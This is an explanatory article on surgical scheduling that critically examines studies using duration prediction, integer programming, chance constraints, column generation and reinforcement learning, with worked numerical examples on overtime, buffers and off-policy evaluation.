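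In the test year, 78.1% of the knee predictions and 75.4% of the hip predictions were within 30 minutes of the real duration. These are routine operations whose lengths vary little, which makes the result less impressive. The study also gives mean squared errors of 0.898 and 0.916, which cannot be in minutes. If the researchers rescaled the durations to have a variance of 1, as is common with neural networks, the models explained only about a tenth of the variation between patients.

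The predictions went into an integer program, a planning problem in which each decision is a whole number (here, yes or no). Lex and colleagues modelled it on their own hospital, which does more elective joint replacements than any other in Canada. It had five theatres, 11 surgeons, a five-day week and 30 minutes of cleaning between operations. A minute of overtime after 5 pm cost twice as much as an empty minute before it. They compared three rules on sharing rooms:

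- **One surgeon per room.** Each surgeon has a room for the whole day, and the program fills it from that surgeon's own waiting list.
- **At most two surgeons per room.** Two surgeons can split a day, but neither can work in a second room.
- **No limit.** Surgeons can move between rooms during the day, as long as their own operations do not overlap.

For each rule they simulated 104 weeks, drawing patients at random from the 2019 operations. They repeated this with waiting lists of 250 to 1,500 patients and with 10- or 15-minute time slots, which made eight combinations. These are the weekly averages for 1,000 patients and 15-minute slots:

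| Rule | Overtime, minutes | Unused theatre time, minutes | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One surgeon per room | 1,041 | 261 | 124.8 |
| At most two surgeons per room | 1,039 | 242 | 124.9 |
| No limit | 1,435 | 670 | 124.6 |

The no-limit rule had the most overtime and the most unused time in all eight combinations.

### Why the freest rule did worse

On paper, the no-limit rule cannot lose. Every plan that obeys one of the stricter rules also obeys this one, so the best no-limit plan must be at least as good if each operation takes its predicted time. Lex and colleagues believe that the real durations reversed the order because surgeons carried delays from room to room. It could happen like this:

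1. The program books surgeon 1 to finish in room A at 10:30 and start in room B at 11:00.
2. The operation in room A overruns by 40 minutes. Room B is clean and staffed, but it stands empty until 11:40.
3. The next patient in room B belongs to surgeon 2, who starts 40 minutes late and is then 40 minutes late for an operation in room C.
4. All three rooms finish late because of one wrong prediction. With one surgeon per room, only room A would have.

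This would explain why overtime and unused time rose together, since a room that is idle in the morning until its surgeon arrives is still in use after 5 pm.

An operation starts when the room and the surgeon are both free. Suppose each is equally likely to be on time or 30 minutes late. If the surgeon has been in that room all day, the two are late together, and the average delay is 15 minutes. If the surgeon comes from another room and the delays are independent, both are on time only a quarter of the time, so the average delay is 22.5 minutes. The average delay rises even though the predictions are no worse, because each start time depends on more of them.

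Lex and colleagues did not test this explanation, for instance by counting the delays that spread between rooms. They also note that the two looser rules needed a lot of computing for long waiting lists. If the solver stopped before it found the best plan, overruns would not account for the whole gap. But two results favour their explanation. The no-limit rule did just as badly with a short list of 250 patients, and the two-surgeon rule did well despite its heavy computing.

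### Predicted durations against averages

To see what the predictions added, Lex and colleagues built the same weeks from the average duration of each type of operation, which they describe as the usual practice. They also built them from the real durations, as if the planner had known these in advance. With one surgeon per room, 1,000 patients and 15-minute slots, the weekly results were:

| Durations used to plan | Overtime, minutes | Unused theatre time, minutes | Operations |
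|---|---|---|---|
| Average for the operation | 1,562 | 141 | 125.0 |
| Model's prediction | 1,041 | 261 | 124.8 |
| Real duration | 0 | 0 | 119.0 |

The model saved 521 minutes of overtime a week, or about 21 minutes per room per day, but left 120 more minutes unused. With overtime counted double, the combined total of overtime and unused time fell by 28%. The model's plan was better in 97.1% of the weeks. Each room still averaged 42 minutes of overtime a day.

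The model's saving in overtime depends partly on the length of the time slots. Plans based on averages had about 1,530 minutes of overtime a week with 15-minute slots and about 1,290 with 10-minute slots, while the model's plans stayed near 1,000 with both. A hospital that plans with averages could therefore get almost half of the larger saving by switching from 15-minute to 10-minute slots. Slot length probably matters for these plans because the program had only two average lengths, one for hips and one for knees. Two lengths seldom fill a day exactly, and rounding them to a different slot changes how well they fit.

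### Why a planning program picks underestimated operations

Even if surgeons never change rooms, a plan built from predictions tends to look better than it is. Suppose that every operation on a waiting list takes 100 minutes, including cleaning, and that a model predicts 80 minutes for half of the patients and 120 for the rest. The model's predictions are correct on average. A program that schedules as many patients as possible in 480 minutes will choose six with 80-minute predictions. Their operations will take 600 minutes, so the last one will end two hours late.

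Smith and Winkler (2006) named the general effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. If people estimate the value of several options and pick the one with the highest estimate, it will on average turn out worse than estimated, even if the estimates are unbiased. The entry *Optimizer's curse* reproduces their example of three options that are all worth zero, each estimated with a random error that has a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, all of it error. The average rises to about 1.54 with ten options and 2.51 with a hundred. A planning rule that allows more plans can therefore also widen the gap between the chosen plan's score and its real result.

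The same holds for costs. If ĉ(*x*) is an unbiased estimate of the cost of plan *x*, then

E[min ĉ(*x*)] ≤ min E[ĉ(*x*)],

where each minimum is over all possible plans. The left side is the average score of the plan that the solver picks, and the right side is the true cost of the best plan there is. The solver's plan therefore looks, on average, at least as cheap as any plan can really be. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives this bias for plans that a program chooses and scores on the same data. *Improving ASP-based ORS Schedules through Machine Learning Predictions* (2025), which also checked surgical plans against real durations, notes that a plan with a better score can still turn out to be more overbooked.

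How strongly a program favours underestimated operations depends on its goal. Lex and colleagues' program aimed to fill minutes rather than to fit in more patients, so a short prediction gave an operation no special advantage. The plans based on averages gave every knee replacement the same planned length, so they could not favour underestimated ones, yet they had the most overtime. Favouring underestimated operations is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of overtime in that study.

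Researchers can measure the effect directly in a replay by comparing the average prediction error for patients on the finished lists with the average for the whole waiting list. If the model underestimates by 2 minutes across the waiting list but by 12 on the finished lists, the program is favouring patients whose operation times the model has underestimated. Lex and colleagues do not report this comparison, but they suggest building the scheduling problem into the model's training. *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026) describes such methods, which penalise a model for the bad decisions that its predictions cause.

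### Eight days of endoscopy

Pham, Gachet and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing endoscopic procedure backlog by improving efficiency*, studied a program that is designed to schedule as many patients as possible. The endoscopy units of the McGill University Health Center in Montreal give every patient a 30-minute appointment, although recorded procedures took from 2 to 85 minutes. The researchers trained a model to predict procedure length using data from 1,002 patients and tested it on another 251, with an average error of 5.67 minutes. They added 15 minutes to each prediction for preparation and moving the patient.

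They then compared three methods of scheduling the test patients over eight simulated days in two rooms, each open for 390 minutes a day. The baseline took patients in order of priority and allotted 30 minutes to each. The "greedy" method used the same order with predicted durations. The third used an integer program to choose the patients.

| Method | Patients scheduled | Total overtime, minutes | Overtime per room per day, minutes | Unused time per room per day, minutes |
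|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed 30 minutes | 203 | 208 | 13.0 | 24.1 |
| Predicted durations, same order | 204 | 238 | 14.9 | 14.7 |
| Predicted durations, integer program | 211 | 321 | 20.1 | 9.8 |

Better duration estimates alone made room for one more patient. The integer program added seven more, and overtime was 54% higher than with fixed appointments. The hospital has to decide whether eight more patients are worth 113 minutes of overtime.

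These figures also show roughly how far the plan underestimated the time its patients would need. The integer program could not plan more than 390 minutes per room-day, so its appointments totalled at most 6,240 minutes over the 16 room-days. The actual total was 6,405 minutes, which is 6,240 plus the overtime minus the unused time. The plan therefore underestimated the total by at least 165 minutes, or about 0.8 minutes per patient. This error is small, but the program had little choice of patients because it scheduled 211 of the 251. It had more choice in another experiment, which used a waiting list of 1,000 patients that the researchers had generated from the records. There it scheduled 826 patients, compared with 780 with fixed appointments. The study's headline gain of 5.9% comes from this experiment, but Pham and colleagues do not report its overtime.

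The replay was also easier than a real clinic. Most records had missing or imprecise data on how long patients spent in the room, so the test could not show what happens when preparation takes longer than 15 minutes. The researchers conclude that their tool is "proven effective" in reducing the backlog and improving patient satisfaction. They did not measure satisfaction, and elsewhere in the paper they call for validation in real use.

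### What past records leave out

A replay is a good way to compare plans for the same patients. Without putting anyone at risk, it can show whether a list that is feasible on paper would have run late with real durations. But hospital records describe what happened under the old plans, and they lack some of the information needed to judge a new one.

*A Robust Chance Constrained Approach to Surgery Scheduling* (Caserta, García Romero and Vaquero, 2026) replayed schedules at a private hospital in Madrid using only operations that took place. Such a replay leaves out cancelled operations, which have no duration, so it cannot include a patient who arrived unfit for surgery or the gap this left in the schedule.

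Information about staff is often missing too. Lex and colleagues had no record of when surgeons were available, so they gave each surgeon up to two random days off a week. They put no limits on nurses or recovery beds. Caserta and colleagues did not know which surgeons could do which procedures, so they kept every patient with the original surgeon. In both replays, a plan could look feasible because the records left out a constraint it would have broken.

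Staff also fix problems without recording how. In the Madrid replay, schedules based on average durations produced a 95th-percentile delay that averaged 626 minutes, in theatres that were open for 720 minutes. In a real hospital, a coordinator would have moved or cancelled patients long before anyone had waited ten hours. The new method reduced this delay to 7 minutes, but only compared with a hospital where nobody reacts to delays.

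Another weakness of the joint replacement study is that a surgeon's list in its simulated weeks could combine patients from several hospitals, whose real surgeons worked at different speeds. Mixing patients this way makes the prediction errors more independent, so they partly cancel out. If each prediction error has a standard deviation of 25 minutes and the errors are independent, the error in the total for five operations has a standard deviation of about 56 minutes (25 × √5). In a real theatre, a slow surgeon tends to be slow all day, so the errors are correlated. With a correlation of 0.3, the standard deviation rises to about 83 minutes (25 × √(5 + 20 × 0.3)). Long overruns would then be more common than in the simulation, unless the hospital's model accounted for the surgeon's usual speed.

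Finally, a new plan can change how long operations take. Tuzcuoglu, Keceli and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the effect of familiarity in surgical teams on procedure time*, analysed 33,374 operations at the University of Chicago and estimated that an operation is 1.9 to 3.7 minutes shorter for each standard deviation increase in familiarity between the surgeon and the scrub nurse, who handles the instruments. If a scheduler reduced familiarity by one standard deviation for each of five operations on a list, it would add about 10 to 19 minutes, which would not be included in a replay that uses the old durations.

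Some plans have no precedent in past records. Al Zoubi, Khalaf and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging machine learning and prescriptive analytics to improve operating room throughput*, asked whether an Ottawa theatre that did four joint replacements a day could fit in a fifth. Their data contained no days with five, so they drew a straight line through each day's four finishing times and extended it. As a check, they predicted the fourth finishing time from the first three, with an average error of about 14 minutes. But they used only the 301 of 761 days when the fourth operation had finished on time, and a hospital has to book the fifth patient before it knows whether that will happen. The researchers also acknowledge that they do not know how durations would change once staff used their system.

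### Reweighting the past

Off-policy evaluation is a way to test a new scheduler without assuming that durations stay the same whatever the plan. The method uses only the results of choices that the hospital really made, and gives more weight to those that the new scheduler would be likely to make as well. For *n* past days, the basic estimate is

V̂(π) = (1/*n*) Σ [π(*aᵢ* | *sᵢ*) / π_D(*aᵢ* | *sᵢ*)] × *rᵢ*.

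Here *sᵢ* is the situation on day *i*, *aᵢ* is the list the planners chose and *rᵢ* is the result, such as minutes of overtime. π_D is the probability that the planners would choose that list, and π is the probability that the new scheduler would. The importance weight is the ratio π/π_D.

Suppose a theatre has one long and one short operation each day, and over 100 past days the planners put the long one first 20% of the time. The new scheduler always puts it first. Each of the 20 days with that order gets a weight of 1/0.2 = 5, and the other 80 get zero. If overtime averaged 30 minutes on those 20 days, the estimated average under the new scheduler is (20 × 5 × 30)/100 = 30 minutes. This method is correct on average because the larger weight on a rare choice offsets how seldom it appears in the records. However, the estimate uses only 20 of the 100 days.

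This method works only if the old planners had some chance of making every choice that the new scheduler might make (Jiang and Xie, 2025, *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*). If they always put the long operation last and the new scheduler puts it earlier, every past day gets a weight of zero. The estimate is then zero minutes of overtime, however late the new order would run, and more data of the same kind will not help. Hospital planners follow fixed habits and do not record the probability of each choice, so researchers would have to estimate it.

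The method fails for whole lists. Ten patients in one room can go in 10 × 9 × 8 × … × 1 = 3,628,800 different orders. Even if the old planners had picked an order at random every day, they would have matched the new scheduler's choice about once in 3.6 million days, or once in about 14,500 years at 250 operating days a year. The estimate is zero until a match occurs, and then that single day gets a weight of 3,628,800 and determines the whole result. A list of five joint replacements has only 120 possible orders, but the planner must first choose the patients, and there are about 7.8 billion ways to pick five from a waiting list of 250.

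Treating the list as a series of small choices does not avoid the problem, because the weight is then the product of the ratios for each choice. If the new scheduler is twice as likely as the old planners to make each of ten choices, the weight is 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Jiang and Xie show that the possible error grows exponentially with the number of choices. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) also describes weights becoming extremely large when there are many possible actions, and *Efficient Offline Learning of Ranking Policies via Top-k Policy Decomposition* (2026) reports severe variance when the action is an ordering.

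The second of these papers describes a partial remedy, which is to group similar actions and apply the weights to the groups. A hospital could then compare lists that start with the longest operation with lists that do not, a much narrower question than which list is best. Other partial remedies estimate the value of each choice in each situation, so the records need to cover only individual choices, not whole sequences, but these methods depend on further assumptions about the model that makes the estimates. Hospitals could also collect better data by choosing at random when two orders look equally good. For complete lists, though, researchers usually resort to replay and accept its assumption that durations do not depend on the plan.

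### Checks that make a replay more credible

The easiest improvement is to test on a later period. Lex and colleagues kept back the final year for testing, whereas Pham and colleagues split their patients at random, so their model could be trained on operations from the same weeks as those it was tested on. Caserta and colleagues replayed ten consecutive periods of two to five days in 2018, estimating durations for each one only from earlier operations. Real durations averaged 1.06 times the estimates, but the ratio ranged from 0.96 to 1.20 between periods, so a test on one period could have been misleading in either direction.

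Later data can also reveal errors that an overall figure hides. Kabata, Ito and colleagues (2025), in *Generalisable prediction model of surgical case duration*, trained a model on operations from two Japanese hospitals and tested it on 17,559 operations from 2024. They describe the systematic bias as negligible, but their calibration line, which relates the logarithms of real and predicted durations, has an intercept of 0.423 and a slope of 0.921. By that line, an operation predicted to take 30 minutes typically takes about 35, while one predicted to take 300 takes about 292. A list of twelve 30-minute predictions would therefore finish about an hour late.

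Testing at other hospitals is rarer. Kabata and colleagues cite a review of 103 studies of machine learning around surgery, of which only 13% had any external validation. Their own test used operations from a later year but from the same two hospitals, one of which supplied 93% of them. The duration model that Rosenthal and colleagues built in Pennsylvania was at least as accurate as existing scheduling at four of the five hospitals in its health system. This is encouraging, but even a hospital in the same system cannot assume the model will work there.

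A simulator should first reproduce the hospital's past results under the old schedule. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric surge optimization during peak seasons*, did this for a children's hospital in Shanghai. Their simulator averaged 2,606.7 operations for a period in August 2025 when the hospital had done 2,595, a difference of 0.45%. This match is weaker evidence than it seems, because they had adjusted the latest start time in each department until the simulator came within 2% of that same period's total.

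A simulator that matches past records can still be wrong about the effect of a change that researchers then simulate. Chen and colleagues predicted 38% more operations if the hospital moved short procedures into shared rooms, assuming that this cut the time between patients by 15 minutes. With a cut of 5 minutes, the predicted gain was 13%. The researchers could not tell from the August records which cut was realistic, because the hospital had not yet run the shared rooms. A short trial in one room would measure the actual cut. The researchers could check the rest of the simulator by fitting its settings to the August records, then comparing its prediction for September with the number of operations performed that month.

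## Guaranteeing that a plan obeys its limits: two planning methods from 2026

A replay estimates how often a plan would have failed on past days. Some planning methods instead come with a proof that their plans obey certain limits. A method from April 2026 uses a learned component to help build plans, but still guarantees that they are feasible when they are made. A method from August 2026 limits the probability that a plan becomes infeasible on the day.

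### Building several weeks out of day plans

In *A Reinforcement-learning-based Column Generation Algorithm for Integrated Operating Room Planning and Scheduling*, Dolatkhah, Hashemi Doulabi and colleagues plan one or more weeks of surgery at a time. Patients with a due date within that period must have their operation by that date. The rest can wait for the next period, but postponing them adds to the plan's cost. Opening a theatre and running overtime also add to the cost, with two hours of overtime costing as much as opening another theatre.

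The usual formulation of this problem has a yes-or-no variable for every combination of patient, day, theatre and five-minute start time. For 120 patients, 5 days, 5 theatres and 120 time slots a day, that is up to 360,000 variables. Dolatkhah and colleagues removed the theatre from each combination, leaving 72,000. They treat all theatres as identical, so the program only has to keep the number of simultaneous operations from exceeding the number of open theatres. It can then assign theatres by taking the operations in order of start time and giving each one any free theatre. The limit on simultaneous operations ensures that one is always free.

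Even the smaller program becomes too large when a hospital plans hundreds of operations over several weeks. Column generation makes the problem manageable by working with day plans, each a complete timetable for all theatres on one day:

1. The program starts with a pool of day plans that each obey the limits for their day.
2. A master problem picks at most one plan for each day, so that every patient with a due date has an operation and the total cost is as low as possible. At this stage it may use fractions of plans, such as half of one Tuesday plan and half of another, which makes it much easier to solve. The solution also gives each patient a price, which is roughly what it costs to find that patient a place.
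3. A subproblem uses these prices to search for a new day plan that is worth more than it costs. If it finds one, the plan joins the pool and the program returns to step 2.
4. When no such plan exists, or time runs out, the program solves the master problem again with whole plans only.

The test in step 3 is a short sum. Let *c* be the cost of a new day plan, πᵢ the price of each patient *i* in it, and δ the price of the day itself, since a new plan for Tuesday displaces whatever the program already had there. The plan is worth adding if

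*c* − Σ πᵢ + δ < 0.

Suppose a Tuesday plan opens two theatres at a cost of 1,000 each and treats five patients with a price of 500 each, and Tuesday's price is 300. The sum is 2,000 − 2,500 + 300 = −200, so adding the plan could lower the total cost by up to 200. If the patients' prices were 400 each, the sum would be +300 and the program would not add the plan.

The master problem requires each patient with a due date to be in at least one chosen plan, so a patient could be booked on two days. Deleting the extra booking cannot break a limit on theatres or surgeons.

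### A small learned component

The learning takes place before step 1, in the genetic algorithm that produces the day plans the program starts with. This algorithm keeps a population of 254 orderings of the patients, turns each into a timetable and repeatedly makes new orderings from the better ones. The learned component chooses among three ways to combine two orderings and four ways to shuffle one.

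This component is a bandit algorithm, which learns by trial which of several options works best. An option earns 1 point when it produces a better schedule and 0.25 when the schedule is feasible but no better, and loses 0.1 when the schedule is infeasible. The algorithm picks the option with the highest average score plus a bonus that shrinks as it uses the option more. If one option's score gets more than 50% above the others', all the scores reset, in case conditions have changed.

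The bandit learns nothing about patients or durations and starts afresh on every planning problem, so it cannot carry over a bias from old hospital records. If it chooses badly, column generation begins with worse day plans and may take longer or end with a more expensive schedule. The schedule still obeys the limits on theatres and surgeons, whereas a policy that acts without a solver needs another safeguard.

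That guarantee depends on checking each day plan before it enters the pool. The subproblem has the limits built in, so its own plans obey them. The starting plans come from the genetic algorithm, so a separate feasibility check has to reject any that break a limit. The master problem does not repeat this check because it uses only the patients and the day that each plan covers. A programming error in the check could therefore put a double-booked surgeon into the final schedule. A validator that tests the finished schedule against every limit would catch this and is quick to run.

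### Speed and quality

The learned component turned out to be unnecessary for an ordinary week. Dolatkhah and colleagues got their headline results without any learning, by giving the smaller program directly to a commercial solver. They tested this on 30 weeks at a hospital in Naples, each with four theatres and 110 to 164 patients. Within two hours the solver found a plan for every week, and the plans cost on average at most 1.49% more than the cheapest possible. On 25 invented weeks with 40 to 120 operations, the figure was 1.23% within an hour.

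The researchers used column generation with the learned start for larger problems:

| Test | Cases | Plans found by column generation | Plans found by an earlier exact method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented, 200–480 operations over 10–20 days | 30 | 30 | 1 |
| Naples weeks merged into two- or three-week periods | 25 | 24 | 22 |

On the invented cases, its plans were about 9% cheaper than those from the best of four simple rules, such as scheduling the shortest operations first. On the merged Naples cases, it beat the earlier exact method in 17 of 25, including three in which the earlier method found no plan. But for one two-week period its plan cost 50,708, compared with 39,625 for the earlier method's plan, and in another case it ran out of memory.

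In every large case that it solved, column generation used its full two hours without running out of useful day plans. The final schedules obey the model's limits, but nobody knows how far they are from the cheapest. Dolatkhah and colleagues recommend using the commercial solver alone for up to about 200 operations a week and column generation for longer periods.

The experiments also don't show how much the learning helped, because they don't include the same method with the bandit switched off. The bandit settled on the same way of combining orderings in every large case it solved, so fixing that choice in advance might have worked as well.

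Dolatkhah and colleagues also tested replanning. They added three emergency operations on the third day of each invented week, kept the first two days as they were and replanned the rest. Total cost rose by an average of 4.13%. But replanning took 66 minutes on average, which is too long for a patient who needs a theatre immediately. The researchers expect it to be much faster for a single day with the number of open theatres already fixed.

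### Which limits the model contains

A solver can guarantee that a plan obeys a limit only if that limit is in its model. The Naples model covers theatres, surgeons, due dates and opening hours. *Integrated Surgical Scheduling with Weekend Bed Occupancy Management* (Cambiaghi, Basso and colleagues, 2026) also uses column generation. Its method has no learned component, and its model includes several limits that the Naples model leaves out.

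| Limit | Naples model | Weekend-bed model |
|---|---|---|
| One operation at a time for each theatre and surgeon | Yes | Yes |
| Surgeons changing theatres | Allowed, with no gap | Not within a shift |
| Theatres that suit only some specialties | No | Yes |
| Cleaning and set-up between operations | No | Yes, depending on both operations |
| Ward beds | No | Yes, with a soft limit at weekends |
| Nurses, anaesthetists and shared machines | No | No |

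Leaving out cleaning time can make a large difference. The Naples plan for the first week puts about 141 operations into 17 theatre days, or roughly eight in each 12-hour day. If cleaning takes 15 minutes and the recorded durations do not include it, the seven gaps between operations add an hour and three quarters to each day.

Letting surgeons change theatres without a gap also risks overtime. In the joint replacement study by Lex and colleagues, plans that let surgeons move freely between theatres had the most overtime once real durations replaced the predicted ones.

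Adding a limit can require changes to the method as well as the data. The Naples model can check surgeons' hours one day at a time. But a patient who has surgery on Thursday may still need a bed on Sunday, so a limit on beds has to go into the master problem, the only part that covers several days together. If theatres differ, the program has to track which room each operation uses, and the saving in variables is lost.

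Both models treat durations as fixed. Dolatkhah and colleagues tested their plans afterwards by randomly varying every duration by up to 20%. They report that a 120-minute buffer in each theatre nearly eliminated overtime and lowered the total cost by about a tenth. This result is less useful than it sounds because the test probably relabelled most of the permitted overtime as buffer. The paper's formula subtracts the buffer from a total that includes two hours of permitted overtime. If the buffer had taken two hours out of the normal day, the hospital would have had to open more theatres or postpone more patients, but the costs of opening theatres and postponing patients didn't change much.

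### Booking time for operations that may overrun

Caserta and colleagues build uncertainty into the planning by using chance constraints, which are limits that a plan must obey with at least a stated probability. For example, a plan might need at least a 95% probability that no theatre or surgeon has two operations at once on Tuesday.

Their program books each operation for its average length plus a buffer. It chooses the buffer from a menu of eight levels, which allow a probability of overrunning between 0.5% and 10%. If an operation has mean length μ and standard deviation σ, and α is the permitted probability of an overrun, the booked time is

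*p* = μ + σ√((1 − α)/α).

This formula comes from Cantelli's inequality, which holds for every distribution with that mean and standard deviation. The quantile rule for a single operation also books a chosen percentile, but it requires the whole distribution. Cantelli's inequality requires only the mean and standard deviation, but it leads to much longer bookings. For an operation with a mean of 120 minutes and a standard deviation of 30, keeping the chance of overrunning to at most 5% requires booking 251 minutes. If the lengths followed a bell curve, 169 minutes would be enough.

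Caserta and colleagues then prove that if every operation on a day stays within its booked time, the day's plan remains feasible. The argument is short:

1. The solver gives each operation a start time and a booked time. No two bookings overlap in the same theatre or for the same surgeon, and every booking ends before closing time plus permitted overtime.
2. If each operation finishes within its booking, the theatre and the surgeon are both free when the next booking begins.
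3. Every operation can therefore start on time, with no double-booking, and the day ends within the permitted hours.

A day can still be feasible when an operation overruns its booking, if there is a gap after it, so the real probability of a feasible day can be higher than the method guarantees.

### From one operation to a whole day

Call a day clean if every operation stays within its booked time. If αⱼ is the permitted probability that operation *j* overruns, and overruns are independent, then

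P(clean day) ≥ (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂) … (1 − αₙ).

The program uses the logarithm of this product, which turns it into a sum that a solver can handle easily. Without assuming independence, the probability that at least one operation overruns is at most the sum of the separate probabilities, so

P(clean day) ≥ 1 − (α₁ + α₂ + … + αₙ).

Suppose a day has eight operations, each with a mean of 120 minutes and a standard deviation of 30:

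| Each operation stays within its booking | Clean day, if independent | Clean day, in any case | Booked time by Cantelli | Booked time for a bell curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | at least 43% | at least 20% | 210 minutes | 158 minutes |
| 95% | at least 66% | at least 60% | 251 minutes | 169 minutes |
| 99% | at least 92% | at least 92% | 418 minutes | 190 minutes |
| 99.4% | at least 95% | at least 95% | 506 minutes | 195 minutes |

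Giving each operation a 95% chance of finishing within its booked time therefore leaves up to a 40% chance that at least one overruns. A 95% chance of a day with no overruns requires about 99.4% for each operation. Under Cantelli's formula, that means booking more than eight hours for an operation that usually takes two.

The 60% figure is the worst case, in which no two operations ever overrun on the same day, so the overruns affect as many days as possible. In practice, overruns often happen together, for instance because a surgeon is slow all day, and this makes clean days more common. If all eight operations always overran together, 95% of days would be clean. On the other 5%, all eight would overrun, and neither bound limits how late such a day could run.

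### Choosing where to put the buffer

The program can choose a different level for each operation because a predictable operation needs less buffer time for the same protection. Suppose two operations have standard deviations of 8 and 64 minutes, and the hospital can spare 400 minutes of buffer. If both operations are given the same probability of overrunning, their buffers are 44 and 356 minutes, and the probability that at least one overruns is at most 6.3%. Moving 36 minutes to the predictable operation, for buffers of 80 and 320 minutes, lowers this upper limit to 4.8%.

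More generally, Caserta and colleagues show that the best buffers are roughly proportional to σ^(2/3), so an operation with eight times the standard deviation should get about four times the buffer. If every operation is equally uncertain, choosing levels separately brings no benefit.

A hospital can use the method to reward high average reliability across days, protect the worst day, or set a minimum reliability for every day. In tests on invented weeks, rewarding the average left some days much riskier than others, because the program improved the days that were easiest to protect. Protecting the worst day made the days almost equally reliable.

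### The capacity that buffers use

Buffers take up a large share of a hospital's capacity. In an invented week with 25 operations in three theatres, the average durations filled 51% of theatre time. Booking every operation at the 95% level filled 93%, and the 99.5% level would have required 189%. In another invented week, even the 95% level would have required 105% of the surgeons' time.

For a week with 50 operations, Caserta and colleagues measured how much overtime a plan must set aside to make an overrun on the worst day less likely. When reliability had little weight in the program, the plan included almost no overtime, and the upper bound on the probability of an overrun that day was 59%. When reliability had a very high weight, the bound fell to 26%, but the plan set aside 876 minutes of theatre overtime and 888 minutes of surgeon overtime. Even then, the plan guaranteed only a 74%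 chance that the worst day would have no overrun, far below 95%. Staff would not necessarily work all the planned overtime, since most operations finish before their booked time ends.

The Madrid replay compares the method with simpler ways of adding buffers. These are averages for the ten planning periods:

| How the plan books time | Days with at least one overrun | Operations starting over 90 minutes late | Overtime, minutes |
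|---|---|---|---|
| Average duration, no buffer | 100% | 3.0 | 597 |
| Average plus 30% | 86% | 0.4 | 598 |
| Average plus 50% | 73% | 0.6 | 603 |
| 10% overrun level for every operation | 29% | 0.2 | 392 |
| Separate level for each operation | 20% | 0.1 | 347 |

Most of the improvement comes from basing the buffer on how much each operation varies. Choosing a separate level for each operation adds less. A hospital could therefore start with a single level for all operations, which is simpler to explain and check.

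Adding 50% to every operation's booked time led to more long delays than adding 30%. Caserta and colleagues attribute this to longer bookings being harder to fit together, which left some theatres with long unbroken sequences while others had unused time. An early overrun in one of those sequences then delayed more patients. In the plans without buffers, each minute of earlier overruns added about 0.2 minutes of delay at the start of a list and 0.7 by the tenth operation. In the plans with separate buffer levels, this rose only from about 0.4 to 0.5 minutes.

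Long delays fell by 97%, from 3.0 operations to 0.1, in planning periods that averaged 122 operations. The 95th-percentile delay of 626 minutes reported for plans without buffers must therefore cover only delayed operations. If it covered all operations, about six per period would have started more than ten hours late, which is more than the 3.0 long delays reported.

The replay also could not show how many patients a hospital would have to turn away to make room for buffers, because the program had to schedule every operation and the theatres had enough spare time for it to do so. In a hospital where operations of average length already fill the theatres, the same buffers would mean fewer patients on each list or long planned overtime.

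### When the estimated durations are wrong

The proof for a clean day covers only theatres, surgeons and opening hours, so two theatres that share an X-ray machine could still need it at once. Like the Naples guarantee, the proof depends on a complete list of limits. The probabilities also depend on accurate estimates of how long operations take and how much they vary, because Cantelli's inequality holds for a distribution of any shape but only with the true mean and standard deviation.

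Suppose a surgeon has done an operation only a few times, and the recorded lengths happen to be similar. The program estimates a standard deviation of 20 minutes when the true value is 40. At the 5% level it adds a buffer of 87 minutes, but with the true standard deviation the probability of an overrun could be as high as 17%. With eight such operations, the guaranteed chance of a day without overruns falls from 66% to 22% if overruns are independent. Without that assumption, it falls to zero. Planning can make this problem worse, because the program gives smaller buffers to operations that appear predictable, even when their recorded lengths are similar only by chance.

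Durations can also change after the hospital has estimated them. Caserta and colleagues simulated this with invented data in which one operation in ten began to take 25% to 75% longer. The share of days with at least one overrun rose from 1.5% to 11.7% with Cantelli buffers, and from 7.3% to 25.6% with shorter buffers taken directly from the percentiles of past durations. The longer Cantelli buffers therefore gave some protection against a change that the estimates did not include.

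They can also hide the change. In the same test, the share of operations that exceeded their Cantelli booking rose eightfold, from 0.3% to 2.4%. A hospital that had booked operations at the 5% level might conclude that its estimates were still sound, because the rate was below 5%. It would notice the change sooner by comparing the current rate with its rate in earlier months.

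## A learned policy that reassigns operating rooms during the day

A buffer helps only until an operation runs past it or an emergency patient arrives. Someone then has to decide what each theatre does next, and replanning with a solver, as Dolatkhah and colleagues did, can be too slow. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Intraday Operating Rooms Scheduling under Uncertainty* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a trained policy that makes each decision in less than a millisecond. In simulation, the policy scored higher overall than six simple rules. It also left more urgent and emergency patients without an operation than some of those rules did, largely because of how the researchers defined the score.

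### A day in theatre as a series of choices

Reinforcement learning applies to problems that consist of repeated choices. The simulated day has six theatres and lasts ten hours, divided into 100 six-minute slots. Every slot requires a choice for each free theatre. The day starts with 55 elective patients. About eight urgent patients arrive one by one, and on some days five emergency patients arrive together.

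The state is the information available for that choice. It includes the time, the queue for each of eight types of operation, and whether each theatre is busy and for how long. It also includes the type of operation last done in each theatre, because switching to another type takes extra time for cleaning and instruments.

When a theatre is free, the policy can start the next patient from one of the eight queues or leave the theatre idle, so it has nine possible actions. Once an operation starts, it runs to its end, and the policy does not receive its actual duration in advance.

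The reward is a number of points. When a theatre starts an operation, it earns

*u* − *c* × *w*²,

where *u* is the credit for that type of operation, *w* is the patient's wait in slots and *c* sets the penalty for waiting. The credit is 8 points for a minor operation, 12 for a moderate one, 30 for a long one and 50 for a complex one. The value of *c* is 0.002 for elective patients, 0.004 for urgent ones and 0.005 for emergencies. An elective patient's wait counts from the start time in a plan that a solver made beforehand, and the policy is free to depart from that plan. Other patients' waits count from their arrival. At the end of the day, each slot of overtime in each theatre costs 0.005 points.

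A policy assigns a probability to each action in every state. Here the policy is a neural network trained to maximize the average total reward per day.

### How the policy learns

An untrained policy chooses more or less at random. Liu and colleagues trained theirs for 1,000 rounds of 16 simulated days each, which took about two hours on an Apple M2 chip with 8 GB of memory. After each round, the training algorithm made an action more likely if it had turned out better than expected, and less likely if it had turned out worse.

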